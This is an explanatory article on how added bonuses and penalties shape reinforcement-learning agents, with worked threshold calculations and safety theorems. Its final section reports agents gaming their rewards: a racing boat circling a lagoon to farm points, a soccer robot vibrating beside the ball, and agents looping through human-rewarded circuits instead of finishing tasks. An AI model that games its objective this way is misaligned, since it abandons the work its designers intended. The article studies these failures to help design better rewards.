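# Modifying rewards in reinforcement learning: how added bonuses and penalties change behaviour and performance

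## Reward in reinforcement learning and what it means to modify it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated building or a conversation, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, without being shown the correct actions, it comes to favour those that bring the most reward in the long run. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. Since the reward determines what the agent learns, designers can often change its behaviour by changing the reward, commonly by adding small bonuses or penalties for particular actions.

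### States, actions and returns

Consider a household robot that carries a cup of tea from the kitchen to a desk. The robot's state is its position in the flat together with anything else that affects what happens next, such as whether the cup is upright. Each action is one step in some direction and takes the robot to a new state. The robot receives a reward of 10 when the tea reaches the desk and 0 on every other step. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) defines a policy as a map from each state to a probability for every action, which allows the agent to sometimes try something new.

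What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the return from time step t as

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted. Barto's reason for discounting is practical: it is mathematically the simplest way to handle an agent that may go on acting without limit.

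Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has two routes. The short one crosses a rug where the cat sleeps and takes three steps, so the reward of 10 arrives on the third step and the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The route through the hall takes five steps, so its return is 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.56. These returns are the Q-values of the robot's two possible first steps. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and choosing the best actions afterwards, where "expected" means averaged over any random outcomes. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, so here it takes the short route across the rug.

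The robot does not start out with these numbers. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, and after every step it corrects the estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. If all the estimates start at zero, the first successful delivery raises only the estimate for the final step. The second delivery along the same route raises the estimate for the step before the final one. On the short route, the third delivery raises the estimate for the first step, where the robot chose its route.

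### Adding to the reward

The modification at the centre of this subject is a single addition:

r′ = r + f

The task supplies the original reward r, and the designer adds a reward f that is positive for good actions (a bonus), negative for bad ones (a penalty) and zero for neutral ones. The agent learns from the sum, the training reward r′. Because a return is also a sum, the return on r′ equals the return on r plus the return on f, so the designer can compare the two in the same units.

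Suppose the designer of the tea robot sets f = −2 for stepping onto the rug and f = 0 for every other action. The robot receives the penalty on the first step of the short route, so discounting does not reduce it.

| Route | Original return | Return on the training reward | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 8.1 | 6.1 | disturbed |
| Through the hall | 6.56 | 6.56 | left alone |

The hall now has the higher return, and a robot that learns from r′ will take it.

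A designer could also multiply the reward, with r′ = m × r, but this is less useful in tasks like the robot's. The original reward for stepping onto the rug is 0, so no multiplier on that step could discourage it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't help either, because the order of the returns stays the same. Multiplication is more useful for making one reward conditional on another. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes a system with a component called the proposer, which builds reward formulas from ready-made scoring functions, using weights and the four operations of arithmetic. One function might give 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for a properly formatted answer. Adding the two scores still rewards a wrong answer in the right format, while multiplying them rewards only answers that are both correct and well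 formatted.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) notes that many practical rewards in robot learning are weighted sums of several functions, with no systematic procedure for tuning the functions or their weights. It can be hard to tell which terms define the task and which the designer added later. In a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) classifies methods by what they do to the original reward. Some replace it with a learned or generated substitute, and others leave it alone and act on the policy or the choice of training tasks. Bahrpeyma reserves the term "reward shaping" for methods that add to the original reward. Mathematically, any replacement can also be written as r plus a difference, but additive methods keep r as a separate quantity against which the agent can be checked.

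The designer must also decide what f attaches to. A penalty on the action "step onto the rug" falls once per crossing, however wide the rug is. A penalty on the state "standing on the rug" falls on every step the robot spends there, and also when somebody pushes the robot onto it. If the floor is slippery, so that a step towards the hall sometimes ends on the rug, a state penalty makes the robot keep its distance, while a penalty on the deliberate step gives it no reason to. The two forms are close relatives all the same. A reward f(s′) for arriving in a state has the same effect on expected returns as an action reward equal to its average over the states the action might lead to:

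f(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′.

How often the robot can collect an added reward matters at least as much. A bonus of 2 that the robot can earn only once is worth at most 2. If the robot earns the same bonus on every step forever, it is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, or twice the reward for delivering the tea. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated human arm movements, may show this effect. In its tracking task, the arm could earn the bonus many times per trial, and smaller bonus weights did better. The researchers suspect this is because the bonuses add up. Still, every bonus weight from 0.125 to 1 gave good performance and plausible movement.

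### Why designers add rewards

The simplest reason to modify a reward is that the task's own reward covers only part of what the designer cares about. A reward of 10 for tea on the desk doesn't account for cats, spills or scratched furniture, so the robot will disregard all of them to save one step. The designer knows about these concerns and can use f to include them in the reward. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, count additional reward functions among the earliest ways designers gave an agent information from outside its environment.

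Another reason to modify rewards is that task rewards are often sparse or late. Bahrpeyma gives the examples of a robot arm that registers success only after reaching, grasping and placing, and a language model that may get a single score from a learned scoring model for an entire response. Devidze describes two problems this causes. Until an agent receives a nonzero reward, it has nothing to learn from and keeps acting more or less at random. When a reward does come at the end of a long sequence, it is hard to tell which action earned it. An agent that has four possible moves and needs one exact sequence of ten will find it by chance about once in a million attempts. An added reward gives the agent feedback sooner. In the Q-learning example, the delivery reward took three runs to affect the estimated value of the robot's first step, whereas the rug penalty affects that estimate the first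 time the robot takes the step.

Labelling actions is also easier than rewriting the task. Without a penalty, the designer would have to fence off the rug or design a new reward for the whole job that weighs time against the effect on cats in every situation. A penalty requires only a way to detect one event and a number to attach to it. Detection is not always simple, though. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that goals such as minimising a passenger's discomfort are typically not directly measurable, so the designer has to reward a measurable stand-in. Their driving example replaces "minimise collisions" with peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An agent may then learn to satisfy the stand-in without achieving the goal.

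Shi and Knox also object more broadly that added rewards tend to reflect the designer's ideas about how to do the task, when the designer really cares about the outcome. In chess, a bonus for capturing pieces reflects sensible advice, but an agent that learns from it may capture pieces even when that loses the game. The objection is strongest when only the result matters and weaker when the conduct itself matters, as with the cat or the experiments that use penalties to keep agents from unethical acts. In those cases the designer still has to choose the size of each reward or penalty, and Shi and Knox note that even experienced practitioners commonly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error.

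### From animal training to reward shaping

The name for this practice comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) describes how, in 1943, Skinner and the students Keller Breland and Norman Guttman taught a pigeon to bowl a ball with its beak. The bird never made a proper swipe for them to reward, so they rewarded anything that resembled one, at first just a look at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations.

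Skinner first used the word "shaping" in print in "How to Teach Animals", a 1951 article in *Scientific American*. To teach a dog to hold its head high, the article advises, pick a horizontal line on the wall, reinforce immediately whenever the head rises above it, and then move to a higher line. A writer from *LOOK* magazine doubted that it was so easy and brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes, with the request that she run up the wall. It took twenty minutes. Skinner had first taught Agnes that a camera flash meant a cube of beef, so that the flash could mark the right movement at the instant it happened, before the meat arrived. (Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky in the breed, since Dalmatians jump.)

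Reward shaping in machine learning uses immediate feedback, as Skinner did, but differs from his method in much else. Skinner's only reward was food, and he kept raising the standard for earning it. In classical reward shaping, the added reward f stays fixed throughout training and supplements a task reward that exists without it. Wiewiora's (2017) encyclopedia entry, *Reward Shaping*, accordingly defines the technique as adding supplemental rewards to a problem's natural reward, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance, to make the problem easier to learn. Methods that revise f as the agent improves, which Bahrpeyma calls dynamic reward shaping, are closer to what Skinner did with the dog.

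Bahrpeyma traces reward shaping from operant conditioning, Skinner's study of how consequences change behaviour, to Dorigo and Colombetti's 1998 work on "behaviour engineering" for physical robots. That year, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The task gave a reward only on arrival, so they added one for riding towards the goal. Bignold and colleagues report that this helped the agent learn faster, while Bahrpeyma describes the better-known outcome, in which the agent rode in circles and collected the bonus repeatedly. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell addressed this problem with potential-based shaping, which computes the added reward f from differences between state scores and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

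### Training reward and original objective

If training goes well, an agent that learns from r + f will score highly on r + f, but that score is a poor measure of success. Suppose the tea robot's designer, worried about spills, adds a bonus of 2 for every step on which the cup stays level. The short route then earns 8.1 for the tea and 5.42 in bonuses, or 13.52 in all. Standing in the kitchen forever with a level cup earns 20, even though its return on the original reward is zero. Training scores also cannot be compared between two agents with different added rewards, because the scores are on different scales.

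According to Bahrpeyma, researchers therefore conventionally train the agent on the sum of the original and added rewards, and evaluate it on the original reward alone. Devidze follows this convention, reporting the expected original reward per episode (one complete attempt at the task) whichever reward function the agent learned from. Other researchers use a measure separate from the reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners choose between reward functions for an agent in a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, and their choice is evaluated by the number of time steps on which the agent is not hungry.

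When f is there only to speed up learning, performance should be judged on the original reward r alone. Devidze lists as a desirable property of any designed reward that a policy optimal for it should also be optimal for the original reward. But the penalty for stepping on the rug is meant to change which policy is best, so it would have failed if it had left the optimal policy unchanged. Judged on r alone, the robot that goes round by the hall scores 6.56, against 8.1 for the one that tramples the cat, and the designer has to accept that loss to get the behaviour they asked for. When an added reward is meant to change behaviour, an evaluation needs the original return, to show how much the change reduced it, and a direct count of the behaviour itself, which for this robot means how often it steps on the rug.

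## How large a bonus or penalty must be to change behaviour

The penalty of 2 kept the tea robot off the rug because the route over the rug was worth only 1.54 more than the route through the hall. A penalty of 1 would have lowered the robot's return and left its route unchanged. To change behaviour, a bonus or penalty must exceed the original reward the agent gives up by complying, which varies by task.

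### A threshold worked out in full

For example, a courier robot might earn 10 when it delivers a parcel and nothing on any other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Its short route crosses a flower bed on step 2 and delivers on step 3. A detour round the garden delivers on step 7. The short route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.10 and the detour is worth 0.9⁶ × 10 ≈ 5.31.

Now the designer attaches a penalty p to entering the flower bed. The robot pays it on step 2, so one step of discounting reduces it to 0.9p, and the detour is better when

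8.10 − 0.9p < 5.31

which means p > 3.10. For a robot that has learned the optimal policy, the switch is abrupt: at p = 3.0 it crosses the bed on every delivery, and at p = 3.2 on none.

A bonus for using the detour has to close the same gap of 2.79. The bonus must exceed 3.10 if the robot receives it on step 2, or 5.24 if it comes with the delivery reward on step 7, because six steps of discounting reduce the later bonus to about half its value.

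The threshold depends on the layout of the garden as well as on the flowers. If the detour took 20 steps, it would be worth only 1.35, and the penalty would have to exceed 7.50. A penalty of 5 would protect the bed in the first garden but not in this one. A designer who doesn't know the length of the detour can set the penalty for the worst case. Crossing the bed is never worth more than 8.10, so a penalty above 8.10 / 0.9 = 9 makes crossing worth less than 0, however long the detour is. If there is no detour, a robot facing that penalty stays in its depot, where it earns 0.

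### Scaling and constant shifts

If delivery earned 100 instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 31.0. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how the returns rank, so the size of a penalty matters only relative to the other rewards. Course notes from Dublin City University give the example of a punishment of −100, which is minor when most rewards are +1,000.

The notes also show that in a task that never ends, an agent with only two reward levels behaves the same whatever the two numbers are, as long as the better outcome has the higher one. Rewards of 10 and 9 lead to the same optimal policy as rewards of 10 and 0. With three levels, a designer can still set two freely by rescaling and shifting the rewards, but where the third lies relative to those two affects which action is best. The courier robot's rewards are 10, 0 and −p, so its route depends only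 on the ratio of p to 10, which must exceed 0.31.

Adding a constant c to the reward on every step of a never-ending task also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Every policy collects the constant forever, so every Q-value rises by the same amount, c / (1 − γ), which is 10c at γ = 0.9. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) derives the combined effect of both changes on Q-values by applying them to each reward in the discounted sum.

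If the task ends when the agent succeeds, the constant rewards or punishes the agent for taking its time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a simple case, a grid world where every step towards a goal costs 1. Change the −1 to +1, and every optimal policy avoids the goal, because reaching it would stop the income. In the courier's case, suppose the robot receives c on every step up to and including delivery, after which the episode is over. A delivery on step n is then worth

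10c + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × (10 − 9c)

and staying in the depot forever is worth 10c. As long as c is below 1.11, the bracket is positive and earlier delivery is better. Above 1.11 the bracket is negative, every delivery is worth less than none, and the robot never leaves. With c = 2, the short route is worth 13.52, the detour 15.75 and the depot 20. (The tea robot's bonus for a level cup was a constant of this kind.)

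The same paper describes a consequence for learning reward functions from human judgements. A common method shows people pairs of equally long stretches of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the judgements contain no information about the constant, and the learned reward may include one that reverses the task. In the paper's tests on grid worlds where episodes can end early, the method performed catastrophically without a correction. Forcing every episode to the same length removes the problem, because every policy then collects the constant the same number of times.

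A negative constant, or step cost, makes the agent hurry. It can also increase the size of the other penalties needed. With a step cost of 1, the courier's short route is worth 5.39 and the detour only 0.10, since the cost applies at each of the detour's seven steps. The penalty needed to keep the robot off the flower bed therefore rises from 3.10 to 5.88. A designer who tunes the penalty first and then adds a step cost may find that the robot crosses the bed again.

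### When the good route is risky too

So far the detour has been perfectly safe, and there has been no upper limit on the penalty. Suppose instead that the detour runs along the edge of the bed, and that on step 2 the robot has a 10% chance of slipping into the flowers. The slip costs no time, but the robot pays the penalty. The detour is now worth

5.31 − 0.1 × 0.9p = 5.31 − 0.09p

The robot takes the detour when the penalty p is between 3.44 and 59.05. Below 3.44 it takes the short route. Above 59.05 even a one-in-ten chance of the penalty outweighs the delivery, so the robot never leaves the depot.

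| Chance of slipping on the detour | Penalties for which the detour is best |
|---|---|
| 0% | above 3.10 |
| 10% | 3.44 to 59.05 |
| 30% | 4.42 to 19.68 |
| 50% | 6.19 to 11.81 |
| 70% | none |

The lower limit rises because the robot can now incur the penalty on either route, and only the difference in expected penalty affects its choice between them. The robot always enters the bed on the short route and enters it one time in ten on the detour, a difference of 0.9, so the threshold rises from 3.10 to 3.10 / 0.9 = 3.44. If the chance of slipping is 70%, no penalty makes the robot take the detour. It takes the short route until p reaches 9 and then stops delivering.

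Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turned this dependence on chance into a general formula. They consider tasks that end either safely or unsafely, with no discounting, and define a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending. Their "Minmax penalty" gives an unsafe ending a reward of

(R_MIN − R_MAX) × D / C

unless the lowest ordinary reward is already lower. R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy takes to reach an ending. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of ending safely. If the agent's choices hardly affect that chance, C is close to 0 and the penalty has to be enormous.

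Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with lava next to the starting position. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random move sometimes replaced the one it had chosen. As the researchers raised the probability of a random move from 0 to 0.5, their algorithm estimated a larger penalty, and the agent took longer and safer paths. The formula is better read as giving a sufficient penalty than the smallest one that works. The researchers present it as a strict boundary below which every penalty is unsafe, but in their own four-state example, a smaller penalty computed from C alone also produced safe policies for some settings. A smaller penalty is also enough whenever the safe route happens to earn more reward.

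The theory considers only policies that are certain to reach an ending, so its agent cannot refuse to move. It assumes that wandering forever has a return of minus infinity, which holds in the lava world because each step subtracts from the return. The courier robot loses nothing by waiting. Subtracting 1 per step makes staying in the depot forever worth −10, and the detour with a 10% slip is then the best choice for penalties between 6.53 and 112.2. This change nearly doubles both limits, but an upper limit remains. Real agents have also stopped acting under heavy penalties.

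### Immediate and delayed penalties

Discounting makes a penalty less effective the later it comes after the action it is meant to deter. If an action brings a gain of 1 now and a penalty n steps later, the penalty must exceed 1/γⁿ to outweigh the gain, where γ is the discount factor.

| Delay in steps | Penalty needed at γ = 0.9 | Penalty needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
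| 20 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 37,649 | 2.7 |

If a gardener inspects the bed and issues the penalty 20 steps after the robot crosses it, the courier's threshold rises from 3.10 to about 25.5. An immediate penalty is also easier to trace to the action that caused it.

Sometimes the delay lies in the world itself. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use the example of a car that is already too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The collision is still some steps away, but no action can prevent it, and the mistake was to accelerate earlier. A penalty on the collision has to reach back to that earlier choice. Let H be the greatest number of steps between the point of no return and the violation, and suppose that after the violation the agent receives −C on every step forever. The most an unsafe choice can earn is the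 highest reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by −C from then on. A safe choice earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, forever. Comparing the two returns gives a sufficient penalty:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 1.87 per step when H is 10, and 193 when H is 50. With γ = 0.99, which Thomas and colleagues used in their experiments, C must exceed only 0.11 per step when H is 10.

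Raising γ can therefore make a penalty more effective. It also reduces how much the courier loses by arriving four steps later, so at γ = 0.99 a penalty of 0.39 is enough to protect the bed. But if safe behaviour reduces the agent's reward at every step, a higher γ gives more weight to those future losses, which can raise the necessary penalty again.

### The Safe Value Functions theorem

Practitioners often put a large penalty on failure and choose its size by rule of thumb. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked whether some finite penalty is always enough, and whether a larger penalty than necessary does any harm. Their theorem gives conditions under which using a large penalty is exactly right.

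The result assumes that each action has one certain outcome, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent that enters a failure state cannot return. It also assumes that the agent starts somewhere from which it can avoid failure forever, and that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within a time limit H, as in the example of the car. Massiani and colleagues add that the result also holds, with a higher threshold, for failures from which the agent can recover. It therefore covers the courier robot without slipping, which tramples the flowers and drives on.

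Under these conditions there is a finite threshold p*, and for every penalty above it, each optimal policy avoids failure and earns the highest original return that any failure-free policy can. For tasks that proceed in steps, a sufficient threshold is

p* = [G + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V] / γᴴ

G is an upper limit on the return the agent can collect after failure has become unavoidable. V is the lowest value, assuming the agent stays safe, of any state from which it can do so. The middle term compares immediate rewards, where r_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead to a safe state and r_in is the lowest for one that does. The threshold therefore rises when behaviour that leads to failure earns high rewards or when staying safe earns low ones. Dividing by γᴴ increases the threshold exponentially the longer failure takes to occur.

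Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It earns −1 per second while it drives along the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end, and +1 per second while it falls off the near edge, until it hits the ground. These rewards favour jumping. If the shelf takes five seconds to cross and rewards shrink by a factor of 2.7 for each second of delay, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 to deter jumping when the fall lasts one second, 13.7 when it lasts two and 295 when it lasts five. Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one bad state leads to another, the designer should penalise the one that occurs first, which here means penalising the robot for leaving the shelf.

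In a second example, a simulated satellite, the penalty needed depends heavily on the other rewards. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and γ is 0.6, which makes the agent very short-sighted. When the only reward is 1 for resting at the target point, any penalty above zero satisfies the theorem, and the agent would stay safe even without one, because a failed satellite earns nothing. When the researchers instead gave the reward for being near the target at any speed, the satellite could collect it while speeding past the target towards failure, and the necessary penalty rose to 111. With a different reward, which penalised high speed and thruster use, it was 136.

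Larger penalties do no harm here because a completely safe policy exists. If the courier robot does not slip, its detour is worth 5.31 whether the penalty is 4 or 4 million, because the robot never incurs the penalty on that route. Raising p only lowers the value of the short route.

The slipping robot violates the assumption that actions have certain outcomes. Its detour carries a 10% chance of the penalty, so increasing p makes the detour worse as well. Only staying in the depot rules out entering the flower bed, and a large enough penalty makes the robot stay there. This is the right policy if the goal is zero risk, but the designer wanted parcels delivered with few accidents. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances when some policy can still rule out failure. When none can, they expect penalties to harm performance and recommend a limit on risk instead.

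A penalty is a clumsy way to express such a limit, even if the robot never slips. Suppose the gardener tolerates one crossing in ten deliveries. The best policy would take the short route at random one time in ten. But if the penalty is below the threshold, the optimal robot always crosses, and if it is above, the robot never does. Exactly at the threshold, the two routes tie, so every mixture of them is equally good. Massiani and colleagues give a two-state example in which the best policy under a risk limit takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. Only a penalty of 10 makes this policy optimal, and it makes every other probability of taking the dangerous action optimal too.

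The theorem also describes optimal policies, which an agent still has to learn. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems in algorithms that approximate values, so they suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. Experiments support this advice. In the lava world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to −5 and found that small penalties gave unsafe policies while large ones lengthened training. Thomas and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated robots, where a larger C led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward. However, a designer can rarely calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, because the formula requires knowing which states make failure unavoidable and what safe behaviour is worth. Some methods therefore adjust the penalty automatically during training.

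### Policies that stay random

These thresholds assume that the trained agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Many algorithms deliberately keep the agent somewhat random, which helps it explore. They do so by entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for randomness to the return. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It is 0 for a policy that always does the same thing and about 1.39 for one that picks among four actions with equal probability. A number called the temperature, τ, sets how much this counts. The optimal policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to

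exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

where Q includes the entropy reward the agent can expect later. Every action keeps some probability, however bad it is.

Suppose the courier makes a single choice at the depot, between the short route and the safe detour. A penalty of 4 would be more than enough for a deterministic robot, but at a temperature of 1 it leaves a 31% chance that the courier crosses the flower bed. The designer needs a penalty of 8.2 to reduce that chance to 1%, or 28.6 if the temperature is 5, and no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

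The size of rewards now matters, because the temperature is measured in the same units. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10, which makes the policy less random. The size of rewards also matters when the extra term keeps a policy close to a reference policy, as is usual in training language models. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, and neither does multiplying both the reward and the term's weight β by the same factor.

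Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, extended the safety theorem to entropy-regularised agents, again for worlds without random outcomes. They proved that no finite penalty exactly reproduces the policy of an agent forbidden to take unsafe actions, but a large enough penalty comes as close as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state is safe whenever a safe one exists. This matters because engineers often have a trained agent always take its most probable action when they deploy it.

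That threshold depends on the temperature. In a grid world with a cliff, the researchers calculated the smallest penalty that made the most probable actions safe, and found that any fixed penalty eventually failed as the temperature rose. The cliff traps the agent but does not end the episode, so a fallen agent keeps collecting entropy reward for moving at random. An agent beside the cliff collects less because it has to avoid one of its four moves. At high temperatures this difference makes falling more attractive, so the penalty has to grow. If falling ends the episode, the agent loses its future entropy reward, which acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature.

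A designer may still want a high temperature because, when the penalty is large enough, it leads the agent to keep its distance from danger. Massiani and colleagues trained agents to lean a pendulum towards an angle of 40°, which the motor was too weak to hold, with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90°. They then disturbed the trained agents with random forces. At one level of disturbance, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided tipping over in 16% of trials, and those trained at 0.9 in all trials. The more robust agents held the pendulum closer to upright and so earned less of the original reward. A one-legged hopping robot also withstood stronger disturbances after training at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly, and in some training runs it learned to stand still.

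## Bonuses for good actions, the loops they create and how to avoid them

A penalty well above the threshold often does no harm, because an agent that avoids the penalised action never receives the penalty. But an agent receives a bonus every time it complies. If it can repeat the rewarded action at will, the bonuses may add up to more than the reward for the task, and the agent then gets more reward by abandoning the task.

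Suppose the penalty for the flower bed keeps the courier robot on its detour, which is worth 5.31, and the designer now wants the robot to be friendly as well. It receives a bonus b for greeting a customer. A greeting takes one step, and there is always a customer at the depot door. Greeting on every step forever is worth

b / (1 − 0.9) = 10b

which exceeds 5.31 as soon as b is above 0.53. A delivery pays 10, so a bonus about a twentieth of that size is enough to ensure that no parcel ever arrives.

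No bonus makes the robot greet a few customers and then set off. Greeting n customers before delivering is worth

10b + 0.9ⁿ × (5.31 − 10b)

The best n is 0 when b is below 0.53, because the bracket is then positive. When b is above 0.53 the bracket is negative, and another greeting always increases the total. Each greeting delays the delivery by one step, which reduces the delivery's value by a tenth of 5.31, or about 0.53. This trade-off is the same for every customer, so if greeting one is worth the delay, greeting the next is too.

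The thresholds below show that the loop becomes more attractive as the agent becomes more far-sighted. The last column assumes that each greeting becomes a five-step conversation, with the bonus on the first step.

| γ | Value of the detour | Bonus that stops deliveries, one-step greeting | Bonus that stops deliveries, five-step conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.31 | 0.53 | 2.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.41 | 0.094 | 0.46 |
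| 0.999 | 9.94 | 0.0099 | 0.050 |

The simplest remedy is to give the bonus only once per parcel. The threshold is still 0.53, but above it the robot now greets one customer and then delivers, as the designer wanted. Its state has to include whether it has already greeted someone, so that it can tell if the bonus is still available. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) draws the same distinction between one-time milestone bonuses and bonuses on every step, which can favour longer episodes. It adds that a one-time bonus can still change which actions are best. For example, with a penalty of 3.2 on the flower bed, the courier's short route is worth 5.22, slightly less than the detour. A single bonus of 1 for passing a customer on the first step of the short route raises its value to 6.22, and the robot crosses the flower bed again.

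### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat race

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent received the bonus on about half of each circle, as it got closer to the goal, and no penalty on the other half.

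*Shaping*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), retells the story slightly differently, with a bonus for balancing. That bonus could also fail, because the accumulated balancing rewards may outweigh the reward for arriving, and an agent that risks a fall whenever it turns towards the goal may keep circling instead. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a different mistake, which was to reward progress without penalising its reversal.

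*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). A player can touch the ball many times in the time it takes to score once, so this bonus can create a loop even though it seems sensible to reward possession, which usually comes before scoring.

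The third well-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route but get nothing directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that was trained on this score and found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, hitting them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. The points for hitting targets were the game's own reward, not a bonus added for training, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent did well on this original reward, so an evaluator who looked only at the score would have missed the problem.

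### Positive circuits

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. But two years earlier, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had found that human feedback can itself produce such loops. They studied agents whose only reward comes from a person who watches and presses one key for approval (worth 1) and another for disapproval (worth −1). The agent fits a model to these signals to predict the person's reward for any action in any state, and learns from the predictions.

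People who train agents this way tend to be generous with reward, even when the agent performs badly. Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 trainers from earlier experiments, 27 of whom had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 to drive a car up a hill. One trainer had given equal amounts of positive and negative reward. The other 45 had given more positive than negative, including the trainers of eight Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines in a game.

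Generous rewards are harmless if the agent considers only the next reward. If it also considers later rewards, there is often what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to its starting state with a positive total reward. An agent with a discount factor of 1 can collect unlimited reward by repeating the circuit, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and stops further reward. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step gives a return of about 50, which may be more than a trainer ever gives for reaching the goal.

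Their first test used mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each of the 19 trainers' feedback and trained agents on every model at 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and all of them drove in a circuit. The agents had still learned to collect reward, since for all 19 models the predicted human reward per episode was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

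However, the trainers had given this feedback to agents with γ = 0, and might have treated a far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, people therefore trained agents live at the discount factor being tested. Participants recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a grid world of 30 cells, where the shortest path took 19 moves. Each session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps. Knox and Stone compared discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, with seven to ten trainers for each after exclusions.

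Success fell as the discount factor rose. The groups were small, but more robots reached the water all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006). There was no significant difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7. Of the trainers, 86.6% created at least one positive circuit. Some adapted their rewards to the discount factor. At γ = 0 every trainer gave mostly positive reward, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative reward, and one person in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key worked. At each discount factor, the trainers whose robots never reached the water were the ones who gave the most praise relative to blame.

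Knox and Stone then changed the task so that when the robot reached the water, it returned to the start and continued to accumulate rewards. For discount factors below 1, performance was now generally high and no longer depended on the factor's value.

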